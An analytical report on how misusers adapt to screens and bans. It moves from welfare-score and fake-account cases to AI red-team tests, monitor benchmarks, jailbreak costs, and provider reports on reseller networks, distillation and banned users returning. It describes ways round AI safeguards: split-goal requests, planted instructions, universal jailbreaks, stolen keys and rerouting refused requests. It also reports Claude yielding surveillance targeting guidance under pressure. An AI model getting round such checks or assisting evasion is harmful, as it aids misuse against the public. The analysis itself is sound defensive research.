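Payments in Kenya rose smoothly with the score, so participants had no threshold to aim for. Colombia's welfare system had one, as most misuse screens do. In the 1990s the government began interviewing households in poorer neighbourhoods and scoring them from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program that calculated scores, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

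*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. Municipal officials received the scoring formula some time after July 1997. A sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold of 47, with families bunched on the eligible side. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the 2011 version of the study found that the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

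Much of the cheating left traces. In some municipalities, an unusually high proportion of families gave almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% scored below 47 and 91% had their interview after 1997. The recorded scores usually matched the answers, so the cheaters had mostly changed the answers and let the official program calculate a qualifying score. A few municipalities instead recorded many scores of zero, which the answers could not have produced.

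Local politics explains much of the pattern, and in each period people responded to what they believed the rule was. In the early years, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and many local politicians held more interviews around election time, which was strategic but not necessarily corrupt. Once people understood that the score mattered and officials had the formula, efforts shifted to influencing the score.

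The break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were close and an extra vote mattered more. Some evidence suggests it was smaller where more community organisations and newspaper readers could monitor officials. This fits the theory that a higher chance of detection discourages people from faking a feature, even when everyone involved knows the formula.

Nobody assigned the formula to municipalities at random, so Camacho and Conover had to rule out other explanations. They calculated the same score from national household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, and found no break at 47. The share of interviews in poorer neighbourhoods also stayed about the same, so the break didn't come from officials getting better at finding the poor. These checks, and the break's position exactly at the threshold, make manipulation by far the most likely cause. The records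 are less useful for measuring how quickly manipulation followed disclosure, because the date when officials received the formula is known only approximately.

The case shows what happens when people who control a formula's inputs learn the formula. The New York teachers had similar control because they graded their own students' exams. An ordinary customer of an AI company can't edit the company's records, but a reseller network is more like the Colombian officials, because it may be the only source of information about who its users are.

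People can also change their answers to a question without knowing how a score will use it. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study from Indonesia in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey. They also cite a study from Chile in which stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish helped vendors learn how the checks worked and get around them more effectively.

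### Twitter's mass suspension of fake accounts

In 2013 Twitter (now X) suspended several million fake accounts that merchants had created to sell to spammers. Researchers kept buying from the merchants to see how they coped. The episode shows how quickly sellers can recover when a screen suddenly catches nearly all their accounts, though it wasn't a disclosure because Twitter didn't publish its rule.

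For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account, and the merchants filled 70% of orders within a day. Eight of the merchants tried to sell the researchers the same accounts more than once.

The purchases gave the researchers a large supply of confirmed cases, which most screeners lack. They knew every account was fake and which merchant had sold it. Merchants created accounts with software, which left repeated patterns in the names, email addresses and how it filled in the sign-up form. The researchers built a classifier from these patterns and applied it to every account registered in the previous year.

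Twitter suspended the flagged accounts in stages and monitored appeals for signs of mistakes. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts appealed, and Twitter attributed 93% of those appeals to fraudulent accounts. The researchers therefore estimated that more than 99.99% of the suspensions were correct. That estimate counts only mistakes that led to an appeal, so it misses any honest users who did not appeal.

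The researchers estimated that Twitter had disabled 95% of all the accounts these merchants had registered. Nobody could count the merchants' stock directly, so the estimate is based on the classifier, which recognised 95% of the purchased accounts, and assumes that those accounts were typical of the rest.

The researchers then placed new orders to see what the merchants still had to sell.

| Time of purchase | Accounts bought | Already suspended on arrival | Working |
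|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediately after the mass suspension | 14,067 | 90% | 10% |
| Two weeks later | 6,879 | 54% | 46% |

The price of Twitter accounts didn't rise noticeably. At the median price of 4 cents and without refunds, a buyer would have paid about 40 cents for each working account just after the suspension. Two weeks later, that figure was about 9 cents. One merchant complained that "all of the stock got suspended" and that other sellers had the same problem. Another stopped selling the accounts for a time.

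Twitter had applied the classifier to existing accounts but had not yet built it into the sign-up process, so merchants could restock without changing their methods. The fall from 90% to 54% within two weeks therefore doesn't show that they had learned to beat the classifier. It is better evidence about replacement time, meaning how long banned actors take to return to service, than about how fast they learn a rule.

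Thomas and colleagues also tested how long each pattern stayed useful. For one merchant, a pattern built from the first two purchases recognised nearly every account the merchant sold during the study. Several other merchants changed their patterns at about the same time, around October and January, which suggests that they shared software or resold each other's accounts. The merchants made these changes before the mass suspension, when they were under little pressure, and might have made them much more often if a classifier had been blocking their sign-ups every day.

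The merchants had already adapted to one older defence. Twitter required stronger evidence before suspending an established account than a new one, so merchants created accounts months in advance and advertised them as "pre-aged". A seller who plans ahead can produce old accounts at very little cost, so when a market in accounts exists, account age is a weaker signal than it appears.

Spammers depend on volume more than many people who misuse AI do. A spammer may need thousands of accounts, and producing them in bulk creates the repeated patterns that made detection possible. The 5% of purchased accounts that the classifier missed came in groups too small to form a pattern. Someone who wants a model's help with one piece of malware may need only one account for an afternoon, which leaves no such pattern. Businesses that resell access to AI models are much more like the Twitter merchants.

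How much an extra check deters people also depends on how many accounts they need. The merchants also sold Facebook accounts, at about 10 cents each without phone verification and 45 cents to $1.50 with it. The researchers couldn't test those accounts, and some of the offers may have been scams. If the prices were genuine, phone verification added $350 to $1,400 to the cost of 1,000 accounts, but at most $1.40 to the cost of one.

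## Controlled tests of AI safeguards against adaptive testers

The participants in Kenya and the Twitter merchants adapted to screens that didn't involve AI. For AI models, the best controlled evidence comes from red teams, which are people or programs that try to get forbidden help from a model so that its provider can fix the weaknesses they find. How much we can learn from their results about a leak depends on whether the testers could adapt and what they knew about the safeguards.

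### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a safeguard on a fixed set of examples and counts its errors. In an adaptive test, the testers see the result of each attempt and change tactics after a refusal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a static test and an adaptive test. For the static test, automated attackers wrote prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the prompts about high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the adaptive test, the attackers could read the model's answers and adjust over several turns. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra again did better than its predecessors.

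The static scores depend heavily on which model the prompts were designed to beat. Sol scored only 5.8%, but the attackers had designed the prompts for models like it, and OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that protect the model in normal service. Astra's 97.3% may overstate its robustness, since the prompts targeted its predecessors.

A static test uses a fixed set of requests, so it doesn't measure how misusers would change theirs if information about the classifier leaked. Suppose a classifier catches 950 of 1,000 recorded cases of misuse, and the 50 it misses all involve one uncommon kind of request. If misusers find this out, they can all switch to that kind, and the detection rate could fall from 95% to almost zero. Another classifier might have the same static score but miss 50 unrelated cases that nobody could imitate on purpose, so a leak would not cause the same drop.

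### Two recent static results

In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues published an activation monitor for cyber misuse that has one of the stronger results on a static test. The test set contained 6,282 recorded conversations with AI agents. A language model divided them into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless. The monitor detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks, while a language model reading the text detected 72.7%.

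At a threshold that flagged at most 5% of benign validation conversations, the activation monitor flagged 5.44% of benign test conversations but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The false-positive rate in real use would therefore depend on how many customers do work that resembles hacking. The test also leaves out some borderline cases, because the labelling model gave no label to conversations it couldn't classify.

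Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks by Shade, an automated tester that adapts to a model's replies. Shade had succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts against the model alone. If the attacks flagged by the monitor had been blocked, this rate would have fallen to 0.56%. But Shade never received feedback from the monitor, so it could adapt only to the model. The replay is therefore still a static test of the monitor, and no adversary who knew the monitor took part.

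The improvement looks smaller when counted by kind of harmful behaviour instead of by attempt. Shade had succeeded at least once in 77 of 88 kinds, and in 16 of those 77 at least one success went unflagged. A misuser who learned which attempts went unflagged could repeat them. More queries also help. The researchers' own automated tester, working against fixed defences, achieved half of 100 harmful objectives within 30 queries each and 84% within 256.

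In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested whether monitors flag harm at the right moment, using about 6,200 synthetic conversations between a user, an AI agent and its tools. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent. In others, the user is honest, but an outsider has planted a harmful instruction in something the agent reads. A flag is on time if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the step that carries out the harmful goal.

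The researchers tried 17 monitor configurations. The table compares three that use the same language model, with thresholds that flag at most 10% of benign conversations.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split goals: flagged | Split goals: first flag on time | Planted instructions: flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% | Can't meet the 10% limit |
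| Whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% |
| Latest message only, judging the agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% |

The monitor that judged the tasks together caught nearly all the goals split across them, but it usually raised its first flag too early. It was almost useless against planted instructions, where it flagged 63% of benign conversations even at its strictest usable threshold. Judging the agent's actions instead of the tasks worked almost as well on split goals and nearly solved the problem of planted instructions.

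That difference could matter after a leak, because a misuser can easily reword a request, but the agent still has to take certain actions to reach the goal, just as a spammer's message still has to contain the link. A monitor that judges actions should therefore lose less accuracy when misusers learn how it works. The benchmark's main results can't confirm this, because they come from fixed conversations with no adversary who knew the monitor. Pramod and colleagues state that a good score is no evidence of robustness to an intentional adversary, though an appendix reports an exploratory study of monitors under adversarial pressure.

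Monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent refused to help. When it refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations with most of the language models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because no harm followed. A provider that monitors accounts, though, can use a refused request as evidence about the person who made it.

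### From tester effort to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents, which detection rates don't show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In the paper's example, an imaginary developer wants to show that its assistant adds no more than a set amount of risk. The misusers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

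The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get answers, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the unprotected model's answer). The red team members are specialists who earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company. The results give a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.

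The developer measures bans separately, since testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score instead. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

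The next step converts this lost time into a lower chance of success:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests fulfilled, Q is the number a misuser would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time lost to safeguards and bans. The functions p_pre and p_post give the chance of success after a given time, without and with safeguards. The safeguards don't change what a misuser can eventually achieve, but they make it take longer, and some people give up first. The yearly risk is then

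risk = a × D × the average of p(T)

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success and T is how long a misuser persists. The developer calculates this once for a world with the assistant and once for a world without it. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

Suppose a harmful project needs 60 requests at two a day, so it takes 30 days with an unprotected model. Evading the classifiers adds 20 days. Each misuser also loses ten accounts and needs four days to replace each one, which adds another 40 days. Without AI, the project would take 110 days. Each year, 40 people are willing to spend at least 30 days on it. This number halves with every further 20 days, and a tenth of those who finish succeed.

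| Situation | Days needed | People who persist | Successes a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI assistant | 110 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40 | 4 |
| Assistant with all safeguards working | 90 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Evading the classifiers takes no time | 70 | 10 | 1 |
| Replacing an account takes no time | 50 | 20 | 2 |
| Both | 30 | 40 | 4 |

With all safeguards working, the assistant adds 0.25 successes a year, compared with 3.75 without safeguards. In this example, cheap replacement accounts do more damage than a method for evading the classifiers, because bans cause most of the delay. The two failures together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

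### Which assumptions a leak would break

The calculation's accuracy depends on how closely the testers match real misusers. Clymer and colleagues require the red team to have at least as much information about the safeguards as misusers will have. If someone steals a classifier that the testers never saw, misusers could get past it faster than the tests predicted. The developer would then have to give the testers the stolen classifier and repeat the tests.

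The calculation also treats attempts as independent, so each misuser has to find their own way past the safeguards. After a leak, one person can find a way and the rest can copy it. A universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on many forbidden requests, can reduce the time lost to classifiers to almost nothing for everyone who has it.

Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden release of such a jailbreak. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to finish their projects. They conclude that a developer who responds within one month has time to spare. The three-month figure comes from illustrative settings, and the simulation assumes that the release doesn't attract more misusers. If the release doubled the number of attempts, risk would rise twice as fast.

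If a developer has three months to fix a leak and the repair takes one, it must notice the leak within two months. Clymer and colleagues plan for this by testing continuously, paying rewards for reported jailbreaks, and having testers search the internet and black markets as a misuser would. These measures should reveal a method that circulates widely, but they could easily miss one that a small group keeps to itself.

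The test of identity checks seems especially likely to go out of date. The developer needs to run it only once for a given set of checks, but the time needed to replace an account also depends on who is selling accounts. A new reseller network could cut that time from days to minutes even if the checks stay the same.

Even without a leak, this kind of safety case suits only harms that develop slowly. Clymer and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify when a few requests could cause serious harm, because the developer would have no time to react.

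### How long safeguards have held

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the clearest measurements of how much effort experts need to get past AI safeguards. The main result from 2025, given in the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, is that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

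The time testers need to get past safeguards varies with the kind of harm. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, puts it at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). Providers appear to protect the most dangerous subjects best, so the time for one subject is a poor guide to the time for another.

In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the lab's team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which may describe the same test, reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent.

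Testers often know much more than an ordinary customer. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also turned off some protections and enforcement so that the testers could examine parts of the system separately. A test like this reasonably approximates conditions after a serious leak. If the testers had similar access in the six-hour test, an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer, at least until the same information leaked.

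OpenAI also gave testers special access when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Four private firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which are based on how much forbidden behaviour a method unlocks and how much of the model's ability it preserves. OpenAI's own red team did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting software flaws, and the company then added protections against them. Much of this internal testing used the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies. One part of the automated testing took about 200,000 hours of computing on an A100-class AI chip, counting only the model under test.

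The internal team may have succeeded because it knew more, but it may also have used different methods or made more attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. A provider could measure that effect by randomly assigning equally skilled testers to different levels of information, much as Björkegren and colleagues randomised disclosure in Kenya. The difference in the hours each group needed to get past the safeguards would show how much protection the provider would lose if that information leaked.

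### Price, persistence and skill

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which is closer to what a misuser would pay than a count of expert hours. FAR.AI defined a universal jailbreak as a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given subject. Before making the estimate, it used software to combine known types of attack into several hundred thousand prompts and run them against four models under identical conditions.

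| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

These figures are the cost of a search with FAR.AI's software, and the organisation warns that they aren't market prices. Misusers who split the cost of a search would each pay much less. The differences between models also give misusers a reason to switch to the model with the weakest safeguards.

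Persistence is harder to test, because professional testers continue as long as someone pays them. Clymer and colleagues use a survey of experts to estimate how long misusers persist. In the example above, the number of people still willing to continue halves every 20 days. If it halved every 40 days, the safeguarded assistant would allow about 1.4 successes a year instead of 0.5, even with the same safeguards and test results. Records of what real misusers do after a ban are a better source of evidence on persistence than any red team.

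These tests also don't measure how many misusers have the testers' skill. FAR.AI bases its main figures on an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. Clymer and colleagues deliberately use specialists so that their estimate is cautious when most misusers are novices. But novices don't need that skill if an expert shares a jailbreak with them. If 100 people use a jailbreak that took an expert six hours to develop, the work averages less than four minutes per person.

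## Provider reports: how fast banned AI users return

The main public record of what misusers do after losing an account is the threat reports in which AI companies describe misuse they have found and stopped. These reports contain many examples of banned users coming back, but they rarely date both the ban and the return, so it is usually unclear how long the users took to come back.

The table covers cases from the threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026 and from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

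| Who | What the company did | What they did next | Delay | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology research platform (May 2026) | Banned its accounts | Regained access, then used fresh identities | Days, then weeks | Anthropic |
| Alibaba (May to July 2026) | Banned nearly 5,000 accounts | Moved to a second pool of accounts | "Quickly" | Anthropic |
| Zhipu (2026) | Put stronger safeguards on its Fable model | Switched to models it judged weaker | Not given | Anthropic |
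| An unnamed AI lab (2026) | Rejected most of over 12,000 test requests | Scaled up the methods that worked | Not given | Anthropic |
| "Stop News" influence operation (2024 to 2025) | Banned its accounts | Returned and made fewer images | Up to a year | OpenAI |
| Scam centres (2025) | Banned their accounts | Restarted with changed behaviour | Not given | OpenAI |

Only the biology case has a delay precise enough to use in a calculation, and even there "days" could mean two or six.

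### Returning after a ban

The biology case began when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus, including how easily it spreads. The classifier blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a zero-retention service, which hid the content from Anthropic.

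In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and told the authorities and other affected AI companies. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The scientists who used the platform may not have lost access at all, because they could still reach Claude through Anthropic's zero-retention partners.

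Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and doesn't say they intended harm. The case is good evidence of how fast an organised business can replace its accounts, but weaker evidence of how fast a lone attacker could.

OpenAI first exposed "Stop News", a covert influence operation from Russia, in October 2024. A year later it reported banning more accounts that worked for the operation. The year between the reports is only an upper limit on the replacement time, since the operators could have returned much earlier without OpenAI noticing. They had once made unusually many images with ChatGPT, but now they used it mostly to write text and video scripts, and they made the videos with other companies' tools. The French agency VIGINUM also observed that the operation's use of AI images fell drastically after OpenAI and Meta published reports on it. This is one of the few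 changes that someone other than the provider measured, though the timing alone can't prove that the reports caused it.

OpenAI finds that scam centres very often start again after a ban and change some of their behaviour. One network asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its messages, after months of online discussion about dashes as a sign of AI writing. Removing them may have made victims less suspicious, but it hid nothing from OpenAI, which could see the request.

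In 2026 OpenAI banned another Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp. According to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI also took steps to make it harder for the same people to regain access. The report gives no figures on whether those steps worked.

Some misusers prepare for bans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operation that used ChatGPT to edit its internal work reports. The operators planned backup accounts on Facebook and tried to anticipate how the platform would enforce its rules. Someone who prepares backup AI accounts in the same way can replace a banned one almost immediately.

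A Russian group that built software for a military drone swarm had such a reserve, whether or not it planned one. It began the project in mid-May 2026 with accounts it had opened months earlier, and it used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. These had a harmless history, like the "pre-aged" accounts that merchants sold to Twitter spammers.

### Reseller networks and distillation

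The largest cases in these reports involve distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic treats it as misuse when a competitor covertly distills Claude.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI labs (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the labs went through reseller networks. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. These networks replace each account they lose with a new one.

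At this size, the time needed to replace any one account hardly matters. A network of 20,000 accounts that loses 500 a day and opens 500 a day would keep its full capacity, even though the average account lasts only 40 days. To reduce that capacity, the provider would have to ban accounts faster than the network can open them, or find what the accounts have in common and ban them together.

Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, but a second pool was available to replace them. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, and Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A reseller with several large customers can keep a shared stock of accounts and use it for any customer whose accounts have just been banned.

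Campaigns differed greatly in how heavily they used each account. The averages below come from dividing Anthropic's totals, assuming that every account was active throughout.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3,500 | 3 million in a day | 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 in 10 days | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 in 20 days | 13 |
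| Moonshot | 5,380 | 300,000 in 10 days | 6 |

An account that sends 860 requests a day stands out, but one that sends six looks like an ordinary customer. Moonshot's requests were also varied, because many came from its own customers. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently forwarded these customers' questions to Claude and shown them Claude's answers. Monitoring one of these accounts alone would reveal very little, so Anthropic looks for signs that link accounts to each other and to an organisation.

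All three labs that Anthropic named in February appear again in its September report, along with four others. Anthropic's count of exchanges rose from 3.4 million to over 23 million for Moonshot, and from 150,000 to 12.1 million for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges took place in 14 days. The campaigns may have grown, or Anthropic may have become better at finding them. Either way, the bans and publicity did not stop these labs for long, if at all.

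The February report also describes MiniMax redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. This figure doesn't measure evasion speed, because MiniMax was switching to a better product rather than evading a ban or a detector. It does suggest that a large operation can redirect its traffic quickly once it has working accounts.

Two labs found other ways to get the data they wanted. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it didn't need accounts to get that material. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, and Anthropic concludes that it did so to collect customers' exchanges with American models.

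Resellers also use stolen API keys. Thieves take the keys from legitimate customers and sell them to brokers, who supply networks that use each key until its allowance runs out. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. A Russian-speaking criminal group set up its system to switch to a victim's keys automatically as soon as it obtained them. The provider can't simply ban the account in these cases, because it belongs to the victim.

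### Learning from refusals

A misuser who still has an account can change the request instead. The unnamed AI lab in the first table sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different way of making Claude reveal its private reasoning. Anthropic rejected the vast majority, but the lab then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked. If only one request in a thousand had succeeded, the lab would have found 12 working methods.

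This is a leak through outcomes, the kind that Lowd and Meek studied in spam filters. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, 12,000 requests would take about six minutes. Limiting failures per account might not help much. If a network spread the requests over 1,000 accounts, each would send only 12, and the provider would have to notice that the failures belonged to the same experiment.

People also adapt within a conversation. Claude refused to write a surveillance report for an account linked to Chinese security services, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. It refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer but did worse when the developer divided the work into smaller tasks and sessions. This is a real-world case of the weakness that Pramod and colleagues' benchmark tests with split goals.

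The criminal group that switched automatically to stolen keys also wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. It attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model, but all of them failed.

### Moving to a weaker model

Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after the model's safeguards degraded its attempts. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which Anthropic saw they chose because they considered the safeguards weaker. Fable's safeguards therefore worked, but some of the effort moved to an older Anthropic model.

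A block achieves more when the alternative is much weaker. One researcher worked on bird flu viruses for several weeks, and all the exchanges were with two of Anthropic's weakest models because its classifiers blocked this kind of work on the stronger ones. The company estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help, much less than a better model would have provided.

After the bans in May, the developer of the chikungunya platform automated displacement by changing the software to send more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would refuse. Before release, a test checked that none of these requests reached Claude. Anthropic's classifiers would then have flagged fewer requests from the platform even though its customers were asking for the same things. Anthropic learned about the change because the developer had used Claude to write much of the code, describing the change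 as a fix for excessive refusals.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) dates the attempt to mid-October. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports, which suggested to OpenAI that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The people behind the wider effort ran Chinese models on their own computers, where no provider could ban them.

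Misusers won't necessarily move to models without such controls. The Chinese operators who planned backup Facebook accounts were using ChatGPT to criticise the growth of American data centres. OpenAI calls it ironic that they chose an American model for this, and could not determine why they did.

Companies can detect some displacement by comparing information. OpenAI told Anthropic about an actor who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption, and Anthropic then found and removed a political operation in Kenya that was using Claude. In another case, Anthropic exposed an influence operation in 2025 that turned out to involve an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

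Distillers also target several companies. In a February 2026 memo to a US congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to avoid detection, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google has also reported disrupting attempts to extract the capabilities of its Gemini models. These accounts don't show whether a block at one company sent anyone to another, since a lab could have used all three from the start.

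### The arithmetic of replacement time

Suppose a provider takes d days to detect and ban an account, the misuser takes r days to return, and this cycle repeats. The misuser has access for this share of the time:

d / (d + r)

The table gives some results, along with the cost of each day of access if an account costs $20.

| Days until ban (d) | Days until return (r) | Share of time with access | Account cost per day of access |
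|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2 | 83% | $2 |
| 5 | 2 | 71% | $4 |
| 10 | 4 | 71% | $2 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | $2 |

The share depends only on the ratio of r to d, so halving the time to a ban has the same effect as doubling the time to return. To cut access from 83% to 50%, the provider has to ban accounts five times as fast or make returning take five times as long. A provider that already detects most misuse within a day or two may find it easier to slow returns. Faster bans also make each day of access more expensive.

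If the operator of the chikungunya platform took three days to return after a ban and was banned again 30 days later, it would have access 91% of the time. Both durations are guesses, but an operator that returns within a few days has access less than half the time only if the next ban also comes within a few days.

The d in the formula has to be the average, not the median. Suppose nine of a misuser's ten accounts last one day each and the tenth lasts 91 days. If the misuser takes two days to return after each ban, the median of one day would suggest they have access 33% of the time. The average is ten days, so they actually have access 83% of the time. A provider that reports a median detection time could make its enforcement look much more effective than it is.

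Operators who keep accounts in reserve can maintain access after a ban. Suppose a pool of accounts takes 30 days to build and lasts ten days in use. An operator with one pool has access 25% of the time. An operator with four pools, used in turn and rebuilt after each ban, never loses access. If the provider links all four pools and bans them when it detects the first, access falls back to 25%. This is a strong reason to trace accounts to an organisation before acting, as Anthropic now tries to do with reseller accounts. However, the known accounts may stay open in the meantime.

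The formula also assumes that everyone comes back. If half of misusers give up after each ban and accounts last ten days, the average misuser uses two accounts and gets 20 days of total access. If only a tenth give up, the average misuser uses ten accounts and gets 100 days. Halving d, the time an account lasts, halves total access in both cases. A longer wait between accounts reduces total access only if it makes more people give up.

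The share of time is the wrong measure for some misuse because the work is finished before a ban could realistically happen. A reseller account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. In about an hour, one customer used it to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A ban also doesn't disable what a user has already built. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models and kept working.

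### What access costs

The $20 in the table is an assumption, and misusers may pay much more or much less. A large operation can spread the cost of each account over many exchanges. At $20 each, 3,500 accounts would cost $70,000. If they lasted ten days at Alibaba's peak rate, that would be about a quarter of a cent per exchange, before any charges for using the model. Banning the accounts in half the time would double that to about half a cent, which is unlikely to deter a company training its own models.

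Advertised prices for resold access can be misleading. Anthropic found a group that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly connected its customers to a different model. The group also stole customers' Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers. A survey of advertisements would have recorded the group's price as the price of Claude.

Genuine resellers may also charge less than they pay for access, because some save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI labs. Stolen keys also lower resellers' costs, since the keys' legitimate owners pay for the usage. If a provider makes accounts more expensive to open, for example by requiring identity verification, resellers who sell conversations or use stolen keys could absorb part of the increase.

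Researchers could get a more reliable price by buying access, as Thomas and colleagues did with Twitter accounts. They would have to check which model answered and how long the access lasted. Duration matters because a $5 account that works for one day costs the misuser more per day than a $20 account that works for ten.

### Who is missing from the reports

Providers can only report the misusers they catch, and they choose which of those to write about. Anthropic says its case studies cover the most notable and novel misuse it has found, not typical misuse. It banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, AI Productivity reports, and only a small fraction of them could appear as case studies. The proportion it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% over that period. This may be because attackers became more dangerous or because Anthropic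 got better at finding the dangerous ones.

This selection can distort return rates in both directions. Suppose a provider bans 100 misusers and 40 of them return. It recognises ten of the 40 and publishes the three most striking cases. The true return rate is 40%, but the provider would estimate 10% from its own records, and a reader who sees only the published cases might conclude that everyone returns. The misusers who return without being recognised are probably the most skilled, so readers may learn little from the published cases about how the best of them avoid detection.

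Anthropic's report is also missing late returns. It was released on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, and covers activity disrupted up to August. That allows three or four months of follow-up for the accounts banned in May and a few weeks at most for those banned in August.

The choice of subject also affects what the reports contain. OpenAI's June 2026 report covers Chinese influence operations, and its newer *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers Russian and Iranian ones. Influence operations publish their output, so outsiders can help trace them. Someone who uses a model privately to plan a theft leaves no public posts to compare.

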